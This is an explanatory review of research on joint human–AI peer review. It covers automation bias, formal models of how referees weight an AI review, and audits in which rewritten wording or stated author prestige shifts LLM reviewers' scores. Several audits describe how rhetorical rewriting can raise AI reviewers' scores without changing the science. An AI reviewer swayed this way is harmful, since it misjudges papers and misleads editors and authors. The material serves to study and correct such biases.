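# Do human referees correct or compound the biases of AI reviewers? The evidence on joint human–AI peer review

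## How people and AI reviewers judge papers together, and what is in dispute

In peer review, a journal or conference asks specialists to judge a paper before deciding whether to publish it. In joint human–AI peer review, a specialist makes that judgement with help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The LLM may write a complete review of the paper, comment on the specialist's draft review, or answer questions in a chat window.

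LLM reviewers are known to score a paper differently in some cases even when its science has not changed. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had an LLM rewrite the prose of papers and found that AI reviewers then scored them higher. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that LLMs disadvantage papers from lower-ranked institutions. At the large conferences, though, people still decide which papers to accept. They read the AI review before deciding, and might correct its bias, pass it on or make it worse.

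An *AI reviewer* here means an LLM that reads a paper and produces a written review, a score or both. A *referee* is a human reviewer, and an *unaided* referee works without AI reviews or other AI help.

### How a paper gets its verdict

In computer science, conferences publish full papers and often count for as much as journals. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the 2026 round of one of the largest, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Each main-track paper received a little under four reviews on average. A referee describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, rates its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), with no neutral score between 3 (weak reject) and 4 (weak accept). The authors then answer the criticisms.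 An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, runs the referees' discussion, weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs discuss the borderline cases and help the programme chairs make the final decisions. At a journal, an editor does most of what the area chair does.

Many papers are borderline, meaning that their scores leave the decision open. ICML accepted 26.6% of its 2026 submissions. Across the papers that Kim and colleagues compared, the average score was about 3.3, with a standard deviation a little above 0.7. Raising every referee's score by half a point would move the average paper past the midpoint between weak reject and weak accept, but it would do little for a paper that every referee wants to reject outright.

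AI entered peer review because submissions grew faster than the supply of referees. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Over the same years, submissions to CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730. Willing referees were becoming scarcer well before that. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, cite a study of five journals at which the share of invited referees who accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017. Overload also makes reviews noisier, which leads to more submissions. As Jessica (2026) explains in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a noisier system gives authors more reason to submit sloppy work, since they might get lucky. Meanwhile, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that an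 AI system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar per paper.

### Four arrangements

Venues combine human and AI reviewers in different ways, which differ mainly in how much of an opinion the human has formed before seeing the AI's.

AI help can come before the referee has written anything. Among official programmes, the closest example is an experiment at NeurIPS 2026, another large machine-learning conference. For each paper a volunteer referee reviews, NeurIPS assigns them to work unassisted, to consult an LLM freely, or to consult it with structured guidance. The LLM is built into the website where referees do their work. Referees get its opinion only if they ask, so the experiment still falls short of handing them a finished AI review. But a referee who asks early may not yet have a view of their own to compare with the answer.

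At ICLR 2025, a third machine-learning conference, the order was reversed. Referees wrote their reviews first, an AI system then commented on some of them, and 27% of the referees who received comments revised their reviews. These referees had already committed to a judgement of the paper and were free to ignore the comments.

AI reviews can also go to the people who decide which papers to accept. For the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), senior committee members and area chairs received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. AAAI told its referees that the AI review would contain no ratings or recommendations. This leaves readers without an AI score to rely on, but the review's tone and choice of criticisms could still influence them. Referees of papers that passed the first phase could also see the AI review when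 they later discussed those papers.

Some referees use chatbots privately, without telling anyone. ICML 2026 assigned some referees to a policy that banned LLMs, and 22.5% of those who answered an anonymous survey under that policy said they had used one anyway. The survey left out people whom the conference had caught, and its respondents chose to take part, so the true rate could well differ. Of the area chairs who responded, 46.9% had also used an LLM for their duties, often to synthesise the referees' views. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, cites a wider survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing. Private use is the hardest arrangement to study, because organisers see neither the prompt nor the answer. In the extreme case, the referee adds no judgement to the AI's, and the review is no longer joint. Baumann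 and colleagues report that a text classifier labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, but nobody knows how much thought the humans who submitted them had added.

Rules on using AI in peer review vary widely. Kim and colleagues found that some venues forbid it, some allow help with language only, some also allow help with background concepts, and a few mainly ask for disclosure. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that medical journals prohibit it more often than AI conferences do, and confidentiality is a large part of the reason.

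### Framing, and three cues that carry it

The idea of a framing effect comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked two groups of people to choose between the same two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, but described the outcomes to one group as lives saved and to the other as deaths. In the first group, 72% preferred the programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same expected result, while 78% of the second group preferred the gamble.

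In peer review, a framing effect is a change in how reviewers judge a paper caused by how someone words or introduces it, with the scientific content unchanged. Studies vary at least three cues, which are easy to confuse.

One cue is the wording of claims. *When AI reviews science* (2026) varies how confidently a paper states its findings, so that the same result sounds bold or cautious. Another cue is author prestige, which experimenters vary by presenting the same paper under a famous or an obscure name or university. *When AI reviews science* tests this cue separately, and *Prestige over merit* (2025) is wholly about it. The remaining cue is a statement about AI use, such as a disclosure that an LLM helped write the paper. Such a statement is different from actual AI help, which Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) study in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* by comparing reviews of papers that LLMs did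 and did not help to write. In that comparison, the text itself differs along with whatever the reader believes about it.

Prestige and wording also reach referees differently. Many conferences, including AAAI-26, hide authors' identities from referees, so prestige can affect reviews there only if an identity leaks or a referee guesses it. Wording can't be hidden, and judging it is partly a referee's job. The ICML form asks whether a paper is clear and well structured, so a referee who lowers the presentation rating of a muddled draft has made no mistake. If a referee raises the soundness rating because the abstract sounds more confident, that is much better evidence of a framing effect.

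### How a referee could take over a machine's error

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as when a referee repeats an AI review's claim that a paper lacks a comparison, though the comparison is in the appendix. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a referee skims a faulty proof that the AI review did not mention.

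*Anchoring* is adjusting too little from a number or opinion seen first. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. They had no reason to think the wheel's number was informative, so anchoring doesn't require trust in the source. A referee could therefore distrust AI reviewers and still drift towards a score that one of them had given.

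People sometimes make the opposite error and reject a machine's suggestions even when they are accurate. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) discusses this habit, called algorithm aversion, alongside automation bias. A referee with a strong aversion would not pick up the AI reviewer's framing effect but would still have their own.

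### The two expectations

Many organisers and researchers expect an accountable expert to catch the machine's mistakes. AAAI presented its AI review programme as an additional perspective that would not replace human expertise. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* recommends treating AI output as a list of candidate concerns for the referee to validate or discard. Relying on the referee is sensible because the referee has the paper open, knows the field, and answers for the result. ICML holds referees fully responsible for every word of their reviews, whatever tools they used. In the ICML survey, 83.7% of referees who had used an LLM said they read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. At AAAI-26, only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

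On the other view, a fluent review shapes what the expert notices. A tired reader relies on it to decide which parts of the paper matter and which complaints are worth pursuing, and then checks those. Several referees in the ICML survey avoided LLMs because they wanted to reach their own conclusions before anything could bias them. One who had used an LLM admitted that they had perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment." *Prestige over merit* likewise warns that bias in AI reviews can affect human judgement unless editors know about it.

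Referees' self-reports are weak evidence of whether an AI review influenced them. People who drift towards an anchor usually don't notice, so a referee could sincerely report no change of mind. A record of careful checking also helps less than it seems to. Checking catches false statements, but a review that scores a paper half a point higher because the abstract was confident may contain none, only milder adjectives and a shorter list of weaknesses. To notice that, the referee would need some idea of what the AI reviewer would have written about a plainer version of the same paper, and referees never see that version.

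Unaided referees also miss more flaws than optimists assume. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a medical manuscript. Referees found two on average, and 16% found none. An AI review that points to real flaws could therefore improve referees' judgement even while it skews their scores. In the AAAI-26 survey, 46.6% of committee members agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching. Porsdam Mann and colleagues reasonably conclude that AI help should be compared with refereeing as it is, not with an ideal of it.

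Part of the dispute is over which baseline to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bold wording raises an AI reviewer's score by 0.6 points, an unaided referee's by 0.2, and the score of a referee who has read the AI review by 0.4. This last effect is smaller than the AI reviewer's, which counts as *mitigation* by the human, but double the unaided referee's, which counts as *amplification* by the AI review. Both sides could therefore cite the same result as support. It is the result we would expect if the AI review made up half of the referee's final judgement, a *reliance weight* of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A conference considering replacing its referees should use the AI reviewer as the baseline, while one considering giving its referees an AI review should use the unaided referee.

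As of December 2026, no known study varies both a paper's framing and the referee's access to an AI review in the same experiment. *When AI reviews science* varies the framing, but no human takes part in the judging. The NeurIPS experiment varies the referee's access to an LLM but leaves the papers unchanged. Records of past reviews can't easily fill the gap. Sharma, Joachims and Dean point out that the rating in an AI-assisted review comes from a person who may have accepted, modified or ignored the LLM's suggestions, so a bias in that rating could come from the model or its user.

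## Formal models of what happens when referees see an AI review

To build a formal model, researchers have to specify exactly what a referee does with an AI review, and then anyone can work out the consequences. Such a model cannot measure how far bold wording moves a referee's score. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, model an academic journal. They propose that the journal run its own AI reviewer on every submission and let authors write a short response. Referees then receive the manuscript, the response and the AI review, which makes no recommendation to accept or reject. They use the model to compare how precisely an editor can estimate a paper's quality under this arrangement and with unaided referees.

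### The referee's report as a weighted average

Suppose each paper has a true quality, expressed as a single number. An unaided referee reports that number plus a random error that averages zero. The variance of this error, H, is its average squared size. H is smaller when the referee is more skilled or spends more time on the paper, though each extra hour helps less than the one before. If m referees make independent errors, the variance of their average is H/m, which is a good reason to ask for several reviews.

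The AI review is one more noisy reading of the same quality, with an error variance of A. A referee who has seen it reports a mixture:

report = (1 − w) × own reading + w × AI reading

Here w is the reliance weight. Bhargava and colleagues call the formula an abstraction, since nobody computes an average while writing a review. It still applies to an AI review without a score if we take the "AI reading" to be the verdict that its praise and criticism imply.

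All the referees of a paper see the same AI review, so its error enters every report. If the AI missed a flaw, every report comes out a little too favourable. The correlation between any two referees' errors is

w²A / (w²A + (1 − w)²H)

This is zero when the referees ignore the AI review and approaches 1 as they come to copy it. The editor averages the reports, and the variance of that average is

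w²A + (1 − w)²H/m

Adding referees shrinks the second term but not the first, w²A, which Bhargava and colleagues call a floor. Even with a hundred referees, w²A would remain, because all hundred reports contain the same AI error.

Some reliance is still better than none. The model assumes that the AI's errors have nothing to do with the referees' errors, so a small dose of the AI reading cancels part of the human noise. The variance is lowest at

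best w = (H/m) / (A + H/m)

A more accurate AI reviewer therefore deserves more weight, and a larger or more careful panel should give it less.

In their first numerical scenario, Bhargava and colleagues compare three unaided referees with two referees who see an AI review. Total human time is the same, so each aided referee spends 50% more time than an unaided one. The AI reviewer is poor, with an error variance of 2, compared with about 1.4 for an unaided referee and 1.2 for a referee with the extra time. The reliance weight is 0.2. Three unaided referees give the editor a variance of 0.4762. The two aided referees give a slightly lower variance of 0.4629, with about 0.383 coming from human errors and 0.08 from the AI's error.

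Bhargava and colleagues' formula indicates that this gain comes from the AI's independent reading. They attribute it to the extra time that each remaining referee gets, but two referees with that time and no AI review would give a variance of 0.598, much worse than three hurried referees. Three hurried referees who all saw the AI review would give 0.385, if reading it made them neither faster nor slower. Dropping the third referee therefore loses some of the gain, though a journal that can't find a third may still want to use two referees and an AI review.

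The gain also depends on how much the referees rely on the AI. With these numbers, the two aided referees beat the three unaided ones only if w lies between about 0.15 and 0.31. At w = 0.5, the floor alone is 0.5, so no number of aided referees could match three unaided ones.

Bhargava and colleagues take the weight as given, so they don't explain why referees would end up inside that narrow range. A referee who knew all these variances and wanted their own report to be as accurate as possible would choose H/(A + H), or 0.37, because the accuracy of that report doesn't depend on whether a colleague uses the same AI review. If both referees did this, the editor's variance would be 0.514, higher than with three unaided referees, even though each report would be more accurate than it would have been without the AI review.

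Real referees don't know the variances. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a more general result: the effect of seeing an AI's judgement equals the most an ideal user could learn from it, minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty exceeds the potential gain, the person does worse than they would alone. To avoid the penalty, they would need to know how reliable they and the AI each are, and how correlated their errors are. Bhargava and colleagues set that correlation to zero. This favours the AI reviewer, since a flaw that is hard for a tired expert to spot may well be hard for an LLM too.

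The right weight probably also varies from question to question. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, referee finance conference papers, then checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. The model's scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. The newer GPT-5 showed the same pattern. Publication is only a rough measure of quality, but if the pattern holds, referees should give almost no weight to an AI's opinion of a paper's significance.

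Shared error can also mislead the person who reads the reviews. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models AI credibility labels on online posts. Many users see the same label, so their agreement can look independent even when the label influenced it. An area chair could likewise mistake three similar reviews for independent agreement when the referees all saw the same AI review.

### Adding the framing effect

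Bhargava and colleagues assume that the referee's reading and the AI's are both unbiased, and that seeing the AI review does not distort the referee's own reading. They state that their model covers the variance of the editor's estimate but not directional bias. It therefore leaves out framing effects, such as a preference for bold wording, which helps all boldly worded papers instead of helping some and hurting others as random error does.

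The missing part is simple to add. What follows is an extension made here, not a result from their paper. Let *a* be the number of points by which a framing, such as bolder wording, raises an unaided referee's score on average. Let *b* be the number of points by which it raises the AI reviewer's. A referee who mixes the two readings passes on a share of each shift. Seeing the AI review may also change how the referee reads the paper, so the formula needs one more term, *d*, for the effect of that change on the size of the shift in the final score:

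joint shift = (1 − w)a + wb + d

With invented values of a = 0.2, b = 0.5, w = 0.3 and d = 0, the referee's own reading contributes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the AI review contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the joint shift is 0.29. This is 45% above the unaided referee's shift and 42% below the AI reviewer's, so whether it counts as amplification or mitigation again depends on the baseline.

We should expect this pattern by default. If *d* is zero, the joint shift is a weighted average of *a* and *b*, so it must lie between them. If an experiment found joint reviews to be more biased than unaided ones and less biased than the AI's, we would learn that referees gave the AI review some weight, which few people doubt.

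An AI review can also make referees less biased, whenever *b* is smaller than *a*. Author prestige, unlike wording, can be hidden, so a journal can reduce *b* by removing names and affiliations from the copy that the AI reviewer reads. If the AI can't infer them from the text, *b* is zero, and with d = 0 the AI review cuts the referee's prestige effect by the fraction w. Estimating *a* and *b* requires experiments on unaided referees and audits of AI reviewers.

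The joint shift can exceed both baselines only if *d* is positive. The table varies *d* and keeps the example's other values fixed.

| Change from seeing the AI review (d) | Joint shift | Against the unaided referee (0.20) | Against the AI reviewer alone (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.29 | 0 | no shift left | no shift left |
| −0.09 | 0.20 | equal | 60% smaller |
| 0 | 0.29 | 45% larger | 42% smaller |
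| +0.21 | 0.50 | 150% larger | equal |
| +0.30 | 0.59 | 195% larger | 18% larger |

When *b* is larger than *a*, the joint shift exceeds the AI reviewer's own only if *d* is greater than (1 − w)(b − a). In the example that threshold is 0.21, slightly more than the unaided referee's entire shift. So the most feared outcome of joint review, that people and machines together are more biased than either alone, requires a large change in how the referee reads, but the mildest form of amplification, a joint shift above the unaided referee's, can occur without any such change.

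### What could change the referee's own reading

Referees can make *d* positive by adopting the AI's reasons. Suppose a confident abstract leads the AI reviewer to write that the evidence is "compelling". The referee reads the results section with that word in mind and comes away impressed. They then add the AI's opinion to what feels like their own, so the abstract's framing counts twice.

An AI review may also narrow the referee's attention. An AI reviewer that rates the bold version higher may list fewer weaknesses, and a referee who works down the list then checks less. Bhargava and colleagues worry that referees may treat whatever the AI review covers as already handled, particularly under time pressure. A referee who reads less closely has to rely more on the abstract and the general impression, where framing has most of its effect. Bhargava and colleagues add that a review from the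 journal itself has institutional standing, which could make referees uncomfortable contradicting it. But they also note that people seem to conform less when they think a decision has real consequences, as publication decisions do.

They also worry about overcorrection, in which referees who see many AI-flagged problems raise their standards and reject publishable papers. This would be harmful, but it wouldn't necessarily be a framing effect. If the AI review leads a referee to score both the bold and plain versions half a point lower, the gap between them stays the same. The gap grows only if the AI reviewer flags more problems in the plain version.

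A negative *d* requires the referee to notice the framing and discount it. An AI review might help by pointing out that the abstract claims more than the results support, or by echoing the abstract's language so obviously that the referee becomes suspicious of both. In the example, the referee would have to subtract 0.09 points to get back to their unaided shift, and 0.29 to remove the framing effect completely.

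We can't tell from the size of a joint shift which of these things happened. A shift of 0.29 could come from w = 0.3 with no change in reading, or from w = 0.6 and a referee who discounts the framing by 0.09. The difference matters to a journal that wants to fix the problem, because withholding the AI's score should lower w but won't help much if referees are picking up the AI's reasons.

### Why more referees do not help

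If every referee shifts by 0.29, their average also shifts by 0.29, whether there are three referees or thirty. This shared shift differs from Bhargava and colleagues' error floor, which comes from the AI's random error on a particular paper. It can also occur without AI: if unaided referees all shift by 0.2, so does their average. With or without AI, adding referees reduces the random error in the average but leaves the editor more confident in a score that is still too high.

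The bias can reverse the comparison in the numerical scenario. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Suppose the shifts of 0.2 and 0.5 are in the model's units, d is zero, and referees judge a plainly worded paper without bias. With the scenario's weight of 0.2, the joint shift is 0.26. For a boldly worded paper, the two aided referees then have an average squared error of 0.4629 + 0.26², or about 0.531. Three unaided referees have 0.4762 + 0.2², or about 0.516. The aided panel is now slightly behind, although it was slightly ahead on random error alone. The example shows that we can't use a model without bias to conclude that AI review makes decisions better. It doesn't show that AI review makes them worse, because the values are invented.

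### Who should receive the AI review

Bhargava and colleagues mostly assume that every referee sees the AI review. In a note, they mention withholding it from one referee, which would lower the shared error but forgo any time the review would have saved that referee. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) makes this choice the main subject of *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*.

In Gans's model, an AI assessment already exists, and a referee is useful to the editor for what they add to it. If two referees both read the assessment, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate related parts of the paper and end up with the same blind spots. If neither reads it, they lose any help it would have given their investigations. Showing it to only one referee can be better than either option, because the editor gets one investigation done with the AI's help and another done without it.

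Bhargava and colleagues do not model what referees choose to investigate, as Gans does, but their simpler arithmetic can produce the same ranking. Suppose the editor gives equal weight to the reports of the two referees from the numerical scenario, and the AI review doesn't change the quality of their own reading. At a reliance weight of 0.2, the variance is 0.598 if neither referee sees the AI review, 0.511 if one does and 0.463 if both do, so sharing it with both is best. At a weight of 0.5, the figures are 0.598, 0.499 and 0.650, so sharing it with one is best. The case for withholding the AI review from one referee therefore gets stronger as referees rely on it more.

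With the earlier values of a = 0.2, b = 0.5, w = 0.3 and d = 0, the average shift is 0.2 if neither referee sees the AI review, 0.245 if one does and 0.29 if both do. Sharing the review with one referee therefore adds half as much bias as sharing it with both. An editor who shares it with one referee rather than neither has to believe that the information is worth the added bias. Sharing it with only one also lets the editor compare a referee who saw the review with one who didn't. Gans proposes that journals vary at random who receives the assessment, so that they can measure its effects.

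A journal could instead hide the AI's judgement from referees and combine it with theirs afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this approach with ordinary advice-taking and favours it. In one version, a person and an AI judge a case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. If a journal replaced that second person with a weighted average, the editor could choose w, and referees could not absorb the AI's reasons. The AI's framing effect would still enter the result, in proportion to the weight the editor gave the AI.

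Gans points out that even an AI report delivered after referees submit their reviews can change what they investigate, if they know in advance which issues it will check. For example, a referee who expects the AI to check the statistics may skip them.

### When referees already use AI privately

So far the comparison has been with unaided referees, but many referees use AI on their own. In a blog post, *what to do about ai referee reports*, Gans guessed that about half the reviews he had recently received were substantially or entirely AI-generated. He based this guess partly on stylistic signs, and it is not an estimate for journals in general. He also observed that LLM reviews of his papers tended to raise the same points.

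If referees already consult similar chatbots, an official AI review may not make their judgements much less independent. Gans argues that it can even improve matters, provided it does some of the investigation that referees had been leaving to private tools with similar errors. Giving it to only one referee may still be the best policy. Bhargava and colleagues see another advantage in an official AI review, because the journal knows its contents and can try to estimate how much referees depended on it.

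Private chatbot use also changes the baseline for framing. Suppose referees give a private chatbot a weight of 0.3 and its framing effect is 0.5. With a = 0.2 and d = 0, these supposedly unaided referees already shift by 0.29. If the journal supplies an AI reviewer with a framing effect of 0.3 and referees use it in place of the chatbot at the same weight, the shift falls to 0.23. If they keep the chatbot at 0.3 and also give the official review a weight of 0.2, the shift rises to 0.31. In this example, the same AI reviewer reduces referees' bias if it replaces the private chatbot and increases it if they use both.

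Referees' private AI tools might make the same mistakes as one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten openly available LLMs judge pairs of answers from a standard test set. Their errors overlapped so much that the ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Judges from different model families erred no more independently than judges from the same family. The models were comparing answers, not refereeing papers, but the result is a reason to doubt that two referees become independent by using chatbots from different companies.

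All of this assumes that referees keep investigating. In Bhargava and colleagues' model, the editor decides how much time each referee spends. In Hakobyan's *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), referees choose their own effort and can use AI to produce a plausible report without evaluating the paper. Once the AI's capability reaches a threshold, their effort drops abruptly and editors learn less from the reports. In the joint-shift formula, w would jump towards 1 and the joint shift towards *b*, because referees would do almost no reading of their own that could correct or compound the AI reviewer's bias.

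## Audits that change only the framing and measure the AI reviewer's response

Researchers use audits to estimate *b*, the AI reviewer's own framing effect in the joint-shift formula. They take a real paper, change its wording or the information about its authors, leave the science alone, and have an LLM review each version separately. The framing effect is the average difference in score between two versions of the same paper. Comparing confidently written papers with cautious ones would confuse the effect of framing with that of quality, because stronger papers also tend to have more confident and polished prose.

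### How an audit works

The design comes from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers apply for jobs with matching résumés under different names. An employer would notice receiving the same résumé twice, but an LLM can handle each request without any memory of earlier ones, so an auditor can submit the same manuscript repeatedly, as *Prestige over merit* points out.

Auditors need many reviews to detect a framing effect, because AI reviewers give the same paper different scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review ten unchanged papers ten times each. The scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about half a point on a ten-point scale for four of the models, and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A framing effect of 0.3 points would be undetectable in a single pair of reviews but detectable in an average over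 hundreds of papers.

A model may also recognise a paper, in which case removing the authors' names doesn't make the review blind. Before the titles and abstracts were altered for *Prestige over merit*, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the study's ten papers.

When an LLM rewrites a whole paper to change one feature, it also changes others, and a reviewer may respond to those other changes. Careful auditors therefore make two rewrites that push the feature in opposite directions, and compare them with each other as well as with the original.

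### Changing the wording

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, ran the most detailed audit of this kind. They took 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, spread evenly from the lowest rated by human referees to the highest, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite them. Most rewrites changed one of six features of the prose, in one direction or the other, and some changed all six at once. Including the originals, there were 4,200 manuscripts. Five AI reviewers scored them on ICLR's scale, where 6 is a weak accept and 10 is the top rating.

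The table gives the average change from the original paper, across reviewers, rewriters and review instructions.

| Feature of the prose | Stronger version | Weaker version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing (emphasis on the reported comparisons) | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance (assertiveness of the claims) | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope (breadth of the claims) | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
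| Contributions (how prominently the text lists them) | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register (formality) | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax (sophistication) | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Scores changed with how the text presented its evidence, novelty and scope, but fancy vocabulary made almost no difference. On a ten-point scale, *b* = 0.5 is a realistic value for evidence and novelty. These gaps are large enough to matter for borderline papers. The share of reviews at weak accept or better was 13 percentage points higher with the stronger evidence framing than with the weaker one. The corresponding gaps were 12 points for novelty stance and 9 for scope.

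The gaps for evidence and novelty were also larger in the soundness and contribution ratings than in the presentation rating, so the AI reviewers were not just grading the prose.

These figures depend on which model does the rewriting. The gap for evidence framing was 0.41 points with GPT-5.5's rewrites and 0.77 with Opus 4.8's. There is no standard for how much bolder a rewrite should be, so each effect size reflects both the rewriter and the reviewer.

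Under the standard instructions, stronger evidence framing raised scores by an average of 1.05 points for papers that the AI reviewer had first scored between 1 and 3, and lowered them by 0.19 for papers it had first scored between 8 and 10. This pattern is probably misleading as evidence that bold wording helps weak papers, because most manuscripts got only one review from each model. Many of the lowest scores were therefore partly bad luck, and a second review would have been higher without any rewriting. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they sorted the papers by human ratings instead, the effects did not steadily grow or shrink with quality.

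The easiest remedy would be to tell the AI reviewer to ignore presentation. Li and colleagues tested a strict prompt that demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The prompt lowered the rewritten papers' average score by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, but did not consistently shrink the framing effects. Averaged over all reviewers, the gap for evidence framing widened from 0.46 to 0.72, and the gap for novelty stance from 0.47 to 0.61.

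Macharla Vasu and colleagues looked more closely at how confident wording affects AI reviews. Linguists use *hedges* for words that weaken a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may" and "suggests", and *boosters* for words that strengthen it, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. Six models then reviewed both versions, scoring them on a ten-point scale.

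| AI reviewer | Mean score, confident version | Mean score, cautious version | Papers where confident scored higher | Papers where cautious scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 36% | 10% |
| GLM4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 55% | 19% |

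All six models favoured the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it would accept 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. It also matched human scores better than the human referees matched one another. A conference that chose its AI reviewer for agreement with human scores could therefore still get one that is very sensitive to confident wording.

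Proficiency in English mattered much less. The same researchers had Opus 5 imitate the academic English of native and non-native writers without adding mistakes. Average scores differed by at most 0.1 points, and no model had a significant preference. The difference between the rewrites was detectable, since GPT-5.5 favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the other when instructed to weigh linguistic style. But the test did not cover papers in faulty English, because both versions were of publishable quality.

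The reviews' arguments shifted along with the scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had another LLM label each piece of praise and criticism, and found that confident versions drew more favourable comments on methodology, theory and contribution, as well as on presentation. A review can therefore expose readers to the framing effect even if it has no score.

It is less clear whether AI reviewers reward boldness or punish caution. The first version of *When AI reviews science*, from November 2025, reports a test of 100 ICLR 2025 papers with a single AI reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cautious rewrites scored 0.52 points below the originals on a 0–10 scale, while neutral and bold rewrites scored about the same as the originals. A later version adds GPT 5.1, which scored cautious rewrites 0.26 points below the originals. It also gives exact figures for the bold rewrites, which scored slightly but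 significantly below the originals, by 0.10 points with Gemini and 0.24 with GPT 5.1.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Cautious versions scored significantly below the originals with all six reviewers, but confident versions scored significantly above them with only two. But the cautious versions also departed much further from the originals. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the cautious versions 13.6 and the confident ones 0.8. Machine-learning papers are already confident, so there were few hedges to remove. A more targeted test still supports the asymmetry. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores with all three models tested, while adding boosters to the cautious versions did not reliably raise them.

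### Changing the authors

*When AI reviews science* also reports the largest prestige effect. The researchers added a note to the AI reviewer's instructions, describing the submission as the work of either a flagship machine-learning laboratory or a small team with a sparse publication record. The flattering note raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores by 0.21 points on average, and the unflattering one lowered them by 0.85. The later version reports changes of +0.29 and −0.59 with GPT 5.1.

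Newer models also respond to an author's reputation. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 600 ICLR 2026 submissions to five recent Claude and GPT models and described the author either as a less established researcher with few publications or as a well-known senior one with over 100,000 citations. In four of the five models, the average rating was 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with the second description than with the first.

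Both of these studies state the author's standing explicitly. A real manuscript usually gives only a name and a university, which seems to matter less. *Justice in Judgment*, which shares several authors with the later *Style over Substance?*, gave 252 ICLR 2025 papers affiliations from eight higher-ranked and eight lower-ranked universities and had nine older models review them. The ratings under the higher-ranked and lower-ranked affiliations were equal in 65% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and on whether the conference had accepted the paper. When the ratings differed, every model favoured the higher-ranked university more often. The gap was largest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which, among accepted papers, favoured the higher-ranked university in 25% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 7%.

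*Justice in Judgment* also reports a finer measure, which averages all the ratings a model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. Ministral 8B's actual ratings of accepted papers were tied 94% of the time, but on the finer measure it favoured the higher-ranked university in 69% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27%. The researchers call this a hidden bias. The result is good evidence of the bias's direction, but the measure has two decimal places, so a difference of only 0.01 points can count as favouring a university. A bias that small would rarely change anything a referee sees.

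*Prestige over merit* had GPT-4o-mini evaluate papers attributed to Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities nearby. The less prestigious affiliations lowered its quality scores by about 1% when it acted as an editor and 0.6% as a reviewer, and raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%. The averages are precise because the audit collected 402,500 responses, but they cover only one model and ten papers. A leading journal had already published all ten, so few were close to rejection, where a small penalty would matter most.

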